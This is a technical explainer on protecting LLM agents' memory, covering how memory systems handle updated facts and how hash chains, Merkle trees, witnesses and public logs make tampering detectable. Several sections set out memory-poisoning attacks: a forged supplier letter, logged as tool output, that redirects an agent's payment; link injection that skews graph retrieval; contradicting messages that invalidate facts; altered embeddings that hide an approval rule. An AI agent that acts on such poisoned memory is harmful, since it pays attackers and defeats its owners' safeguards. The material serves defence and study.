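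Much of the 74.8% therefore comes from the raw conversation, which the five rules don't cover. The version of LEDGER+EP that reached this score adds raw passages to every answer. On the coding timelines, it gave the model an outdated or untrusted value in 193 of 512 questions, compared with 16 for the version that searches the conversation only when the ledger has nothing. So a claim that LEDGER had filed as a dispute could still reach the model as a quotation from the conversation.

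### Who decides what a new fact replaces

Most memory systems leave this decision to a model. In the release of Mem0 that Islam and colleagues tested, a model could add, update or delete facts, and an update overwrote the old text. Mem0 answered 27 of 93 questions about earlier dates, while LEDGER answered 69 and full replay answered 74. The systems differ in other ways too, but a system can't use a value it has overwritten to answer a question about the past.

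Mem0 has since stopped overwriting facts, and its current algorithm only adds them. *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (Mem0, 2026) says that updates sometimes erased key information and deletions removed facts that would have been relevant later. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, Mem0 now keeps both locations, and its migration guide, *Platform*, says that retrieval ranks the current one higher. By Mem0's own figures, the new algorithm helped a good deal on most kinds of question. It is still weak at resolving contradictions, scoring 35.7 and 32.5 out of 100 on the two sizes of the BEAM benchmark.

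Mem0 now also stores facts stated by the agent with the same weight as facts stated by the user, so it can remember that the agent booked a flight for 3 March. It presumably also gives the agent's note about account B as much weight as the user's statement about account A.

Zep also keeps old facts, but it resolves conflicts when new information arrives. It uses a model to check for contradictions, then marks the older fact in each one invalid.

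Provenant Memory, the system that Qin and Lu built, also decides at the time of writing. For each new fact, a model chooses one of six operations and code carries it out:

- *Accept* makes the new value current and marks the old one as superseded.
- *Reject* also replaces the old value, but records that it was wrong all along.
- *Contest* keeps the old value current, flags the conflict and attaches the new value as an alternative.
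- *Resolve* settles such a conflict.
- *Revoke* withdraws the current value and returns to the one before it, if there is one.
- The last operation adds supporting evidence and changes nothing else.

Qin and Lu's experiments give a good reason to settle early which update is the latest. They tracked the locations of 140 household objects, mixing each object's moves with those of four others. After eight moves, Provenant Memory still gave the right location every time. A system that retrieved the raw updates and left the model to work out the latest one was right in 25% of cases, even though it had usually retrieved the necessary updates. When Qin and Lu gave the same model the updates in order of arrival, it was right in 94.3% of cases, so it evidently had trouble reconstructing the sequence.

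On LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed, Provenant Memory's precomputed view gave 52.6% correct answers, compared with 69.2% for a plain search over raw messages. People often mention a change in passing, and the model that extracts facts missed many of these changes. It also filed the same attribute under different names, so an old value could remain current under one name after the new value was stored under another. A larger extraction model raised the score to 61.5% but still named attributes inconsistently.

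| System | What decides that an old value no longer holds | What happens to the old value |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, as tested against LEDGER | A model, when writing | Overwritten or deleted |
| Mem0, since April 2026 | Ranking, when retrieving | Kept alongside the new one |
| Zep | A model that looks for contradictions | Kept and marked invalid |
| Provenant Memory | A model's choice of operation, applied in order of arrival | Kept and marked superseded |
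| LEDGER | Code, using a ranking of sources | Kept with an end date |

Only LEDGER makes the source's rank part of the decision. Qin and Lu acknowledge that in Provenant Memory an untrusted observation can supersede a trusted value. *Contest* would be the safest operation for the supplier's letter, but a letter announcing a new account looks like an ordinary update, so the model would probably choose *accept*.

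### The forged letter as a valid update

In an append-only memory where the newest statement takes precedence, the forgery succeeds. The log still has the user's statement about A, but the agent's note about B validly supersedes it. On day 30 the harness computes the view correctly and gives B to the model. Zep describes the same outcome for its own service. The attacker's claim displaces the old fact in current results until somebody repairs the memory, which still holds the evidence needed for the repair.

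LEDGER would do better, provided the letter counts as a document. The user's statement has level 3 and the letter has level 2, so B becomes a dispute and the agent pays A. When such a letter is genuine, however, the agent keeps using the closed account until a user or a tool supplies the new one. LEDGER never retrieves disputes, so the agent wouldn't mention that a letter had arrived.

The forger can get past the ranking if the same text reaches the harness in a different way:

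| Day | Event | Trust level | Rule | Account in the current view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User states account A | 3 | Introduce | A |
| 9 | Letter, logged as a document | 2 | Dispute | A |
| 9 | The same letter, logged as the output of an email tool | 3 | Supersede | B |

The last row is quite likely, since many agents open their email and fetch web pages with tools. Checking that the value appears in the source text doesn't help either, because the forged letter does name account B. Once B is current at level 3, the ranking helps the forger. If the real supplier writes that its account is still A, and the harness logs this second letter as a document, LEDGER will file the correction as a dispute.

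Islam and colleagues list as a known failure of their policy that a wrong tool result overrides the user. Their results don't show how serious this is, because only documents and the agent contradicted the user in their timelines. The reasoning for ranking tool results above the user holds for a migration log, which a program writes as it changes the database, but not for a tool that returns text written by strangers. A harness could give such tools a lower rank, but someone would have to decide for every tool whether outsiders can write any part of its output.

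The forger may not need a tool if the firm has no account on file for the supplier, because LEDGER lets a document introduce one. Islam and colleagues tried requiring a more trusted source even for a first value, which lost nine correct answers and prevented no wrong ones. But the test included no attackers, so the stricter rule had little opportunity to help.

Inconsistent slot names are another weakness. LEDGER compares a claim only with the current value in the same slot, and it treats "inventory" and "inventory-service" as different things. If the model filed the letter's claim under "remittance details" instead of "bank account", there would be no current value to dispute, and B would enter the view alongside A. This is an inference from the rules, and nobody seems to have tested it as an attack.

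### Memories that outlive their sources

Supersession can also fail to reach memories derived from the old records. Suppose an agent has condensed several delivery reports into one memory that a vendor is cheap but unreliable and shouldn't be used again. Reports from two later quarters of good deliveries then supersede the old ones. The log of reports is now up to date, but the memory still contains the warning.

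*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested agents in this situation. Each agent had six one-line memories and could look up the source records behind two of them before choosing what to do. One memory stated a prohibition that a newer record had withdrawn, and looking up its source would have revealed the newer record. In the main run, which concerned a discount the company had decided never to repeat, six models followed the outdated memory in 77.3% of episodes. The rate was 74.7% both in a repeat with different wording and in a version with the unreliable vendor.

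The models could interpret the current record. In the main run, all 32 decisions made after an agent chose to look up the right source agreed with that record, compared with 2 of the 118 made without that choice. Agents looked up the source of the prohibition in only about one episode in five, but in two thirds of episodes when Nakayashiki removed the prohibition from the same memory. Agents seem less likely to check a memory that reads as settled. When one of the two lookups was used for the right source, with the limit still at two, the number of decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

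That fix requires knowing in advance which memory is out of date. Showing the date of the latest source record beside each memory doesn't require this, but it had no clear effect on what the agents checked. Instructing agents to prefer memories that state a limit on an action they were considering worked much better, improving decisions by 89.3 points in a store with three such memories. The scenarios are artificial, and Nakayashiki makes no claim about how often memories go stale like this in practice. The scenarios also didn't include an attacker, although a forger could presumably exploit the same habit by wording a false memory as a firm prohibition on paying account A.

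### Attacks on which entries the agent reads

The current view is usually too large to fit in a prompt, so the harness selects a few entries from it. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can change this selection without forging, altering or removing any record. The attacker in the study is one of several parties allowed to write to a shared memory, such as another agent or the other person in a conversation.

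Some of these memories store facts as a graph, with links between records and the people or things they mention. One of them, HippoRAG2, starts from the entities named in a question and spreads a fixed amount of score along the links. The k records that collect the most score go to the model. Adding links to a record w diverts score to it, and w enters the selection approximately when

π(w) + κ(W) > mₖ

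where π(w) is its original score, mₖ is the score of the last record selected, and κ(W) is the score that new links of weight W bring in:

κ(W) = (1 − α) Σₛ π(s) · W / (W + str(s))

The sum runs over the entities s in the question. The strength str(s) is the total weight of the links that s already has, and α, which is 0.5 in HippoRAG2, controls how often the process restarts from the question. In one example, the wrong record's score was 0.00076 too low for it to be selected, and five new links raised the score by 0.00079. Since everything in the formula comes from the graph before the attack, an operator can calculate in advance which questions are vulnerable.

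Changing the selection doesn't always change what the agent does. In a test where the agent had to work out who should receive a transfer, the attack misdirected 22 of the 499 payments that the agent would otherwise have made correctly. A check on who wrote each record allowed all 22, because the records were genuine.

Supersession gives an attacker a simpler method. Graphiti, Zep's open-source graph memory, marks a fact invalid when a later message contradicts it. Fei and colleagues took long two-speaker conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark and added one contradicting message from the second speaker, which invalidated the first speaker's fact in 158 of 187 cases. An application that searched only valid facts then gave wrong answers to 64% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. This happened even with a filter that removed every fact the second speaker had supported, because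 removing the attacker's claim did not make the true fact valid again.

In the purchasing agent's case, a filter against outside sources would hide account B, but the letter would already have removed account A from the current view. According to Fei and colleagues, Graphiti doesn't record whose message caused a fact to expire. Zep says its commercial service links the fact to the message that invalidated it. That link would help an investigator, but it wouldn't bring the fact back into view.

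The proposed defence is the own-records rule. When the memory selects entries for one party, a link added by someone else counts only if it touches a record that person wrote. Another party also can't make your fact expire in your own view. With the rule and the filter together, the contradicting messages spoiled only one answer. In tests on HippoRAG2, the rule barely affected ordinary retrieval. A cruder defence that discarded records close to suspicious links did more harm than the attack, because those links ended next to the victim's own records.

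The rule depends on knowing who each write belongs to. Fei and colleagues attribute a derived fact to the writer of its source text, so the letter's claim would belong to whoever sent the letter, and account A would stay in view. If a harness recorded only which program performed the write, it would attribute both notes to the purchasing agent, and the rule could not tell them apart.

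## What a hash chain or a Merkle root proves

An attacker who can write directly to the disk, as Cisco's installation script could, can change an append-only log and leave it looking normal. But someone outside the attacker's reach who kept a short hash of the log from before the change can still detect it.

### Hashes and commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, outputs 32 bytes whether the input is a sentence or a whole disk. The same input always gives the same output, and changing one character of the input gives an output with no visible relation to the first.

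A hash function has more possible inputs than outputs, so some different inputs must share a hash. Two inputs that do are called a collision. A hash function is collision-resistant if nobody can find a collision with a realistic amount of computing. Researchers have found collisions for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, but nobody has published one for SHA-256.

A collision-resistant hash can serve as a commitment. If the firm gives its accountant the hash of the agent's memory on day 12, the firm is bound to that exact content, although the accountant hasn't seen it. If the firm later hands over the memory, the accountant can hash it and compare the result with the earlier hash. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) used this property to date documents without revealing them. The secrecy is weaker when an entry has few plausible values, because an outsider can hash each guess and look for a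 match. Adding a random value to the entry before hashing prevents this.

A hash chain or Merkle root does not stop anyone from changing the memory. A tamper-resistant store makes changes difficult, for example by using sealed hardware, while a tamper-evident store lets a checker detect them. "Immutable" ought to mean that nobody can change a record, but it often means only that the software has no command for changing one. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider it impractical to prevent changes when the party holding the records may be dishonest, so they aim for reliable detection. For a payment, detection comes soon enough only if the harness checks the memory before sending the money.

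### A chain of hashes

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each new hash includes the previous one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ H(eₙ))

A hash chain computes hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ), where eₙ is the nth entry, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and h₀ is an agreed starting value. After four entries, h₄ commits to all of them and to their order. Changing e₂ changes h₂, h₃ and h₄. Removing, inserting or swapping entries also changes h₄.

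The drawback is that proving one particular entry is in the chain takes a lot of data. To show that e₂ belongs to a chain ending in h₄, the log's keeper has to supply h₁ and the hash of every entry after e₂. In a chain of a million entries, that averages half a million hashes, or 16 megabytes. In Crosby and Wallach's example of a log with 80 million events, proving that a randomly chosen event is present might take 800 megabytes with a hash chain, but took 3 kilobytes with their tree.

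### A Merkle tree for the supplier's record

A Merkle tree hashes each entry separately and then combines the hashes in pairs until one is left, the Merkle root. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, set out rules for such a tree in RFC 6962, a specification for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. One rule hashes entries and another combines hashes:

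leaf(e) = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ e)

node(x, y) = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ x ‖ y)

The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values zero and one. Without them, an attacker could join the two hashes just below the root and present the resulting 64 bytes as an entry. The same root would then fit both the real log and a log containing only that meaningless entry.

Suppose the purchasing agent's log has four entries on day 12:

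1. Day 1, from the user: The supplier takes payment at account A.
2. Day 1, from the user: Payments to the supplier above 1,000 euros need the owner's approval.
3. Day 9, from the agent: Supplier's account is now B. (Supersedes entry 1.)
4. Day 12, from the agent: The supplier's invoice for 4,000 euros is due on day 30.

The harness hashes each entry to get L₁ = leaf(e₁) and so on up to L₄. It then combines them:

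N₁₂ = node(L₁, L₂)

N₃₄ = node(L₃, L₄)

R₄ = node(N₁₂, N₃₄)

R₄ is the root, and the accountant writes it down. Later she wants proof that entry 3 was in the log on day 12. The harness sends her the entry, its position and two hashes, L₄ and N₁₂. She computes L₃ from the entry, combines L₃ with L₄ to get N₃₄, combines N₁₂ with N₃₄, and compares the result with her R₄. This is called an inclusion proof. She doesn't need to trust the two hashes, because a wrong one would give her a different root. She also doesn't need to see the other three entries.

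Now suppose an intruder changes the limit in entry 2 from 1,000 euros to 10,000, so that the invoice no longer needs approval. The leaf L₂ changes to a new value L₂*, which changes the hashes above it:

N₁₂* = node(L₁, L₂*)

R₄* = node(N₁₂*, N₃₄)

The right half of the tree stays the same. The intruder can replace the old hashes with the new ones, which makes the log consistent with itself, but its root still won't match the accountant's R₄. To make it match, the intruder would have to find another version of entry 2 with the same hash as the original, which is infeasible with SHA-256.

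The mismatch shows the accountant that something in the first four entries has changed. She can't tell which entry it was from the root alone, and the firm needs a backup to recover the old text.

### Adding entries to the tree

By day 34, the log has two more entries:

5. Day 30, from the agent: Paid 4,000 euros to account B.
6. Day 34, from the user: The supplier says the invoice is unpaid.

Under the rules of Laurie and colleagues, the left side of a tree with n entries holds the largest power of two that is smaller than n. With six entries, four go on the left and two on the right:

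N₅₆ = node(L₅, L₆)

R₆ = node(R₄, N₅₆)

The old root, R₄, is now a child of the new root, R₆. To prove that the log has only grown, the harness sends the accountant R₆ and the single hash N₅₆. She combines N₅₆ with the R₄ she already has and checks that the result is R₆. This consistency proof shows that the six-entry log begins with the same four entries in the same order. If the intruder had changed entry 2 in the meantime, the harness would have built the new root on R₄* and could not have found a hash that connects that root to R₄.

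One hash is enough here because four is a power of two. If the accountant had kept the root of the three-entry log, R₃ = node(N₁₂, L₃), she would need L₃, L₄, N₁₂ and N₅₆. She would first rebuild R₃ from N₁₂ and L₃, which confirms that those two hashes belong to the log she saw earlier. Then she would use all four hashes to rebuild R₆.

Proofs stay short because each level of the tree adds at most one hash, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. For a million entries, an inclusion proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, and a consistency proof takes at most one more hash. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype handled 1,750 events per second on a single processor core, or 10,500 with the signing done elsewhere, so writing to such a log would hardly slow an agent that saves a few notes per session. A memory with a few hundred entries doesn't need a tree, since a checker can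 rehash the whole log almost instantly. The tree becomes useful when the log is large, or when the checker shouldn't see all of it.

All of these parts are older than LLM agents. Ralph Merkle described his tree in work on digital signatures in the 1980s. In *How to time-stamp a digital document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) wanted to make it infeasible to backdate a file, even with the time-stamping service's help. Their work introduced the chain of hashes, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), and the company Surety has used the idea since 1995. Surety has published hashes in the New York Times, where it can't alter them afterwards. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta added trees in 1992, and in 2009 Crosby and Wallach showed how to prove efficiently that successive versions of a log contain the same past entries. Certificate Transparency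 applied nearly the same tree to website certificates in 2013. The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) replaced the original specification.

### What a matching root establishes

The guarantee assumes that the checker holds an authentic root for the first m entries, that the hash function is collision-resistant, and that the checker runs the check. If the log then passes, its first m entries match the ones that produced the root, byte for byte and in the same order.

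The first premise fails if an attacker can replace the checker's copy of the root. The next section covers who should keep that copy, as well as logs that someone has cut short or split into two versions. The third premise fails if everyone assumes somebody else is checking. Crosby and Wallach point out that tampering goes undetected in a log nobody examines, and their design assumes at least one honest auditor. The guarantee also covers entries only up to m. If the accountant's latest root is R₄, an intruder can rewrite entry 5 to show a payment to account A, and her check will still pass.

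A false entry also passes verification if the harness recorded it faithfully. Entry 3 contains the forger's account number, and its inclusion proof is valid, but the proof is not evidence of where the supplier banks. An honest employee who quietly corrected B back to A in the file would cause a mismatch. The inclusion proof is still useful after the fraud because it shows that the note was in the log by the time the accountant received R₄ on day 12, so nobody could have added it after the payment to shift the blame onto the agent.

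The same limit applies to the systems this design comes from. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client "could insert garbage", and Laurie and colleagues say that their logs don't prevent anyone from issuing a bad certificate. Certificate logs are still useful because website owners can watch them and recognise certificates they never requested. The supplier would recognise a false account number just as easily but can't see the firm's memory, and the user who can see it may have no reason to doubt the note.

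### What the hash has to cover

A hash covers only the bytes that go into it, and an agent's memory usually has several parts. An entry has text and metadata, such as its date, its source and the older entry it supersedes. It may also have an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. The harness compares this with the embedding of a question, using a search index to find similar embeddings quickly. The embeddings and the index may be stored in a different file or service from the text.

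If the leaves of the tree cover only the text, an intruder could change the source of the forged letter from "document" to "tool", which in LEDGER would raise its trust level from 2 to 3. The intruder could also redirect a supersession mark so that it retires a different entry. Including the metadata in the leaf exposes both changes.

Changes to embeddings are harder to spot by reading the log. An intruder could give entry 2, the approval rule, the embedding of a sentence about office plants. When the user then asked the agent to pay the supplier, the search would not find the rule, and the model would request the payment without seeing it. Every entry's text and metadata would still verify. Removing entry 2 from the search index would have the same effect. There seems to be no published demonstration of this attack, but it requires only that the hash omit something the search uses.

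The harness can include the embedding in the leaf, along with the name of the model that produced it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026) proposes signed embeddings among its defences for agents. The hash should cover the stored numbers, because recomputing an embedding on different hardware can change the last digits and cause a false alarm.

Hashing the index is less practical. Many search indexes are built with random choices, so two correct indexes built from the same entries may have different hashes. The harness can instead rebuild the index from verified entries, just as it recomputes the current view from the log.

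A harness could also require an inclusion proof for every entry that a search returns. That would expose altered or invented entries, but not relevant entries that the search left out. Crosby and Wallach address omissions in searches with exact criteria by storing attributes of the entries in the tree, so that the log's keeper can prove that a list of all entries labelled "payment" is complete. This method is hard to extend to a search by meaning, where no exact criterion separates matching entries from the rest. It also wouldn't help if the agent had labelled the entry wrongly.

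The software around the memory, such as the hook that Cisco's script altered, needs its own protection. A change to the retrieval program or to the rule for computing the current view can hide entry 2 from the model.

### One entry, one encoding

Two programs can store the same entry as different bytes. They may put the date and source in a different order, write a number as 4000 or 4000.0, or store an accented letter as one character or as a plain letter followed by a separate accent. People would read the two versions as identical, but their hashes differ. If the firm moves its memory to a new database that rewrites entries in its own format, every old proof may fail without any tampering, and false alarms like these lead people to ignore real ones.

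A careless encoding can cause the opposite problem, where different entries produce the same bytes. If a program just joins the fields, account "12" with amount "345" becomes 12345, and so does account "123" with amount "45". The two entries then have the same hash, even if the hash function is secure, because its input is identical. Writing the length of each field before its contents removes the ambiguity.

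The harness needs a canonical encoding, a set of rules that gives each entry exactly one byte sequence and never gives two different entries the same one. Storing the exact bytes that were hashed, and never rewriting them, avoids many of the problems with moving entries between databases. Programs must also interpret those bytes in the same way. In JSON, a common text format for data, a record can contain the field "account" twice, once with the value A and once with B. Some programs use the first value and others use the last, so a checker could display A while the agent pays B, even though the hash is valid.

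### MemMark

*MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to the choices a memory system makes while writing. The goal is to establish whose agent produced a memory when the ordinary logs are gone and only a final copy remains.

A memory system often has several acceptable ways to save a new fact. It can update one existing note or another, link the fact to different notes, or phrase it differently. MemMark asks the model for four candidates and a weight for each. It then uses a secret key to choose one, in a way that selects each candidate as often as its weight implies. The sequence of choices carries a hidden 40-bit identifier. For each choice, MemMark also computes a commitment:

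cmₜ = H(ctxₜ ‖ H(Cₜ) ‖ H(πₜ) ‖ ĉₜ ‖ bitsₜ ‖ nonceₜ)

The inputs to each commitment are the context of the decision, the candidates C, their weights π, the chosen candidate ĉ, the part of the identifier that ĉ carries, and a value derived from the secret key and the context. The commitments from one session form a Merkle tree, and the system signs the root. Each record has its own inclusion proof, so a checker can verify that record even if others are missing.

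Zhang and colleagues tested nine kinds of change to these records, using three models and two memory systems, A-MEM and Graphiti. The last column gives the average share of the identifier they could still recover on A-MEM at the highest attack strength.

| Change to the records | Main warning | Identifier recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Editing their contents (five kinds) | Commitment fails | 47% |
| Deleting records (two kinds) | Records missing | 100% |
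| Compaction, which removes a candidate | Commitment fails | 48% |
| Adding fabricated records | Commitment fails | 73% |

The 100% for deletions applies to the records that survived. Zhang and colleagues report the main warning for each kind of change, so the results don't give a detection rate. The warnings probably don't depend on the hidden identifier, because one of the study's comparison systems had the same commitments and signed root without an identifier, and it should detect the same changes. The identifier adds evidence of whose agent made the choices.

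Some changes that set off warnings are ordinary maintenance. Memory systems routinely remove duplicates and merge old entries, and a hash can't show whether a change was a cleanup or an attack. Zhang and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

Zhang and colleagues use "poisoning" to mean fabricated records that an outsider adds to the log afterwards without the secret key. The agent's note about account B, however, would go through the normal process and receive a valid commitment. They warn that successful verification doesn't mean a memory is true or safe, and that inconsistent encoding across systems can make verification unreliable.

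A separate "memory integrity" test measured whether MemMark disrupts normal use. On A-MEM, the share of relevant evidence retrieved fell from 59.7% to 53.3%. On Graphiti, it fell from 23.6% to 23.0%, and failed writes rose from zero to five. This test used only one model. In the main comparison across all three models, answer quality barely changed.

### Agent Memory Guard

OWASP's *Agent Memory Guard*, open-source software that screens what an agent reads from and writes to memory, uses hashes for a narrower purpose. It keeps a SHA-256 hash of each field the developer lists as immutable, such as the user's ID. If something changes one of these fields without going through the guard, the hash no longer matches and the guard flags the change.

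The hashes don't help with text that the agent itself writes. OWASP provides separate detectors for that text, which look for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets, changes to protected fields, unusual sizes and rapid rewriting. Version 0.2.2 of the project can also restore an earlier snapshot of the memory. Protection for embedding databases was then planned for version 0.4.0.

The forged letter would probably get through. A firm is unlikely to make a supplier's bank details immutable, because suppliers change banks. Even if it did, the agent could save "Supplier's account is now B" as an ordinary note without changing the protected field. The detectors would find little to flag in such a plain statement.

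## Who keeps the root, and who checks it

The accountant could detect the intruder's change to the approval rule because she kept the root where the intruder couldn't reach it. If the only copy of the root had been in the same folder as the log, the intruder could have replaced it too. Anyone who can write to the whole store can rebuild all the hashes, and the altered log will pass its own check. Signing the root doesn't help if the signing key is in the same folder.

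*arcaeon-ledger*, a small open-source program that records what an agent does, has this limit, which its documentation explains. The program stores records in one file as a hash chain, and its verify command identifies the broken line if someone edits, deletes or reorders a row. Arcaeon, the maker, first tells users they can prove that nobody altered their record, but its list of the chain's limits is a better guide. On its own, the chain does not prove that the latest rows are still there, that a record is true, or that the named writer wrote it. Someone who rebuilds the chain from its first row ("re-mints from genesis") recreates the writer's name along with everything else. Arcaeon reports tests against editing, deletion and reordering, and it offers outside copies of the hash as an extra layer.

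### Four attacks on a whole log

An attacker who controls the store can change an old entry and recompute every later hash. Deleting the most recent entries is easier, because the remaining hashes are already correct. Deleting entries 5 and 6 from the supplier's log would remove the record of the payment to account B and of the complaint that the invoice was unpaid.

Restoring an older copy also shortens the log, but the old copy comes with its genuine checkpoint and signature from that time. Suppose that after the complaint the user adds entry 7, which changes the account back to A. An intruder who restores the backup from day 12 makes B current again without a key. The accountant's R₄ matches this copy because she received R₄ on day 12.

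The attacker can also keep two versions of the log and show them to different readers, which is called forking the log or equivocation. For example, the harness reads a log in which the account is B, while the accountant receives one in which it has always been A. Both versions can grow normally, and both readers' checks will pass until they compare roots.

### A checkpoint at entry 900

A checkpoint is a signed copy of a log's root and length. Suppose a log has 1,000 entries and the last checkpoint held by anyone outside covers the first 900.

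| What the attacker does | Does the checkpoint expose it? |
|---|---|
| Changes entry 412 and rebuilds the hashes | Yes |
| Changes entry 950 and rebuilds the hashes | No |
| Cuts the log to 870 entries, or restores a copy of that length | Yes |
| Cuts the log to 940 entries, or restores a copy of that length | No |
| Shows two readers different versions of entry 950 | No |

If the attacker changes entry 950 before the next checkpoint, that checkpoint will commit to the altered version, and the original entry will then fail the check.

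The interval between checkpoints therefore determines how much of the log is exposed. Arcaeon advises users to look at the longest gap instead of the average, since an attacker can choose when to act. A firm that sends a checkpoint every hour from 8:00 to 18:00 on weekdays averages about one every three hours over the whole week, but it sends none for the 62 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning. If an agent works over the weekend, all its entries from that time are unprotected. The checker also needs to know the schedule, or an attacker could stop the checkpoints without being noticed.

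A harness can add checkpoints at important moments. If it sends one just before each payment, any later change to the entries the payment relied on can be detected.

### Timestamps, witnesses and public logs

The simplest outside party is a timestamp service, which signs a hash together with the current time. The firm has to trust the service's clock and key. The timestamp proves that this version of the log existed by that time, but the firm could obtain timestamps for two versions and later produce whichever suited it.

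A witness prevents this by keeping a record of what it has signed. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes how the witness receives a new checkpoint with a proof that the log has only grown since the last one, checks the proof, and adds its signature. The witness doesn't examine the entries, so it can't detect a false one. Under *tlog witness*, a specification for such services, a witness only has to keep the latest checkpoint for each log, so it can serve many small logs with little storage.

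One honest witness is enough to show that a log has only grown. Ruling out a fork takes several, because the log's operator could send one version to some witnesses and another version to the rest. Readers can require signatures from k of n witnesses. Two conflicting checkpoints would then need 2k signatures between them, so at least

2k − n

witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness never does. If readers require three of five, a single dishonest witness can make a fork possible. If they require four of five, it takes three dishonest ones, but the system stops whenever two witnesses are offline. In Sigsum, a log for signatures, the reader makes this choice. Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* explains that each verifier has a policy listing the logs and witnesses it accepts and how many signatures it requires.

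An old checkpoint's signatures stay valid, so witnesses alone don't stop someone from restoring an older copy. The harness also has to reject checkpoints beyond a certain age, or record the length of the newest one it has accepted and keep that number where the attacker can't reset it.

A firm can also publish its checkpoints in a log that somebody else runs. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes a general design for this, known as SCITT. The firm signs a statement, which can be just a hash if the content is private. The log service checks the signature and whether the statement meets its admission rules, then adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt that anyone can verify offline.

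The firm must trust the service to maintain one history, although auditors with access to the log can check for inconsistencies. Readers must also trust the firm to some extent. Birkholz and colleagues warn that registration proves only who produced a statement, and that a firm may register some statements and withhold others. If the firm registered checkpoints from two versions of the same memory, a reader could find both by listing everything it had registered, but not by checking a single receipt.

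### What was available in 2025 and 2026

The SCITT architecture was published in June 2026, according to Bortzmeyer (2026), who compares it closely with Certificate Transparency. It is now a proposed internet standard. *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs* (Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud, 2026) specifies how programs would communicate with a SCITT service, but it was still a draft in May. The architecture was written with software supply chains in mind, so a firm would have to adapt it to an agent's memory.

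Rekor, the public log of the Sigstore project, records signatures on software. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned version, with a log valid from 6 October 2025. The new version takes a few seconds to accept an entry because it processes entries in batches, and users get timestamps from a separate service. Sigstore promised to build witnessing into it "soon". Sigstore has since changed its plans and now says the public service will keep version 1 as the default for the foreseeable future, because version 2 requires changes to users' software and the coming move to quantum-resistant cryptography will require more changes. Version 2 runs in production for anyone who opts in.

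Sigstore gives a 99.5% availability target for its public log, which allows almost 44 hours of downtime a year. A harness that needs a fresh receipt for every payment must be able to wait when the log is down.

Witnesses are available for experiments, but a business would have trouble relying on them. transparency.dev reports that custodians around the world hold 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small machines built for witnessing. One team at Google is responsible for the whole network, so readers shouldn't count the devices as 15 independent parties when choosing k and n. Google also runs test and staging witnesses without guaranteed service and describes its production witness as still in preparation. IPng, another operator, has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and is building a production one. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another staging witness, whose monitoring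 doesn't page anyone when the witness fails.

The software is less of an obstacle. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda added a transparency log to a small service in under 500 lines of code to keep the service's operator from secretly inserting false keys.

The software that does the checking can also have faults. Vulners' *BIT-COSIGN-2026-22703 Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions* describes one in Cosign, Sigstore's signing tool. An attacker could attach a genuine Rekor entry for one item to a different item, and Cosign would accept it. Versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 fixed the fault. A harness would have the same fault if it accepted any valid receipt without checking that the receipt covered the right root.

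### Keys that change and counters that only go up

Other remedies work on the machine that holds the log. With forward-secure keys, the software uses a new secret key for each entry and derives it from the last:

kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

tagᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, eᵢ)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that only someone with the key can compute. After tagging entry i, the software computes the next key and deletes the old one. The accountant keeps the first key, k₁, somewhere safe and can recompute every later key from it.

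An intruder who breaks in after entry 950 finds k₉₅₁ but can't run the hash backwards to get the earlier keys. The first 950 entries are therefore safe from rewriting, even though the last checkpoint was at 900. The intruder could cut the log back to 920 entries but couldn't add a valid entry 921. The intruder can forge any entry from 951 on. The firm has to trust that the software deleted the old keys and that no backup contains them.

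A hardware counter helps detect restored old copies. The chip holds a number that can only increase, and the software raises it and includes the new value in each checkpoint, so a restored copy has a lower number than the chip. An enclave, an isolated part of a processor, can hold the signing key and run fixed code that signs a root only if it extends the previous one. It needs a counter too, since an attacker might restart it with old saved data. Both require trust in the manufacturer, and the enclave also requires trust in its code.

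### Wright's blockchain-anchored agent

A blockchain is a public log that many computers maintain together, under rules meant to make old entries very expensive to rewrite. A firm can anchor its memory by putting the root in a transaction. The firm then relies on the chain surviving and on a rewrite costing more than an attacker would gain, rather than on any single company.

Wright (2025), in *On Immutable Memory Systems for Artificial Agents*, designs a whole agent around anchoring. His "Merkle automaton" has a fixed set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. At each step it hashes its outputs into a Merkle tree and puts the root in a blockchain transaction. It may state only what it can derive by formal rules from facts already committed, and Wright counts any output without a valid inclusion proof as a hallucination. He claims that such agents "cannot hallucinate, cannot fabricate,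 and cannot revise history".

Anchoring partly supports the claim about history by giving the public a dated copy of the root that the agent's operator can't change. Entries added since the last anchor are still unprotected. In Wright's sample format, the agent signs each root with its own private key, and no required field refers to the previous root, so someone who got the agent to sign a second root for the same period could anchor that one too. To find the conflict, a checker would have to search the blockchain for every anchor instead of accepting a single transaction from the agent.

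A more basic problem is that Wright's procedure for replacing keys, as written, doesn't require a signature from the old key. Only the new key signs the certificate that names the old key as its predecessor, so an attacker could generate a key and declare it the successor to the firm's key. Requiring the old key's signature as well would close this gap, as long as the attacker hadn't stolen that key.

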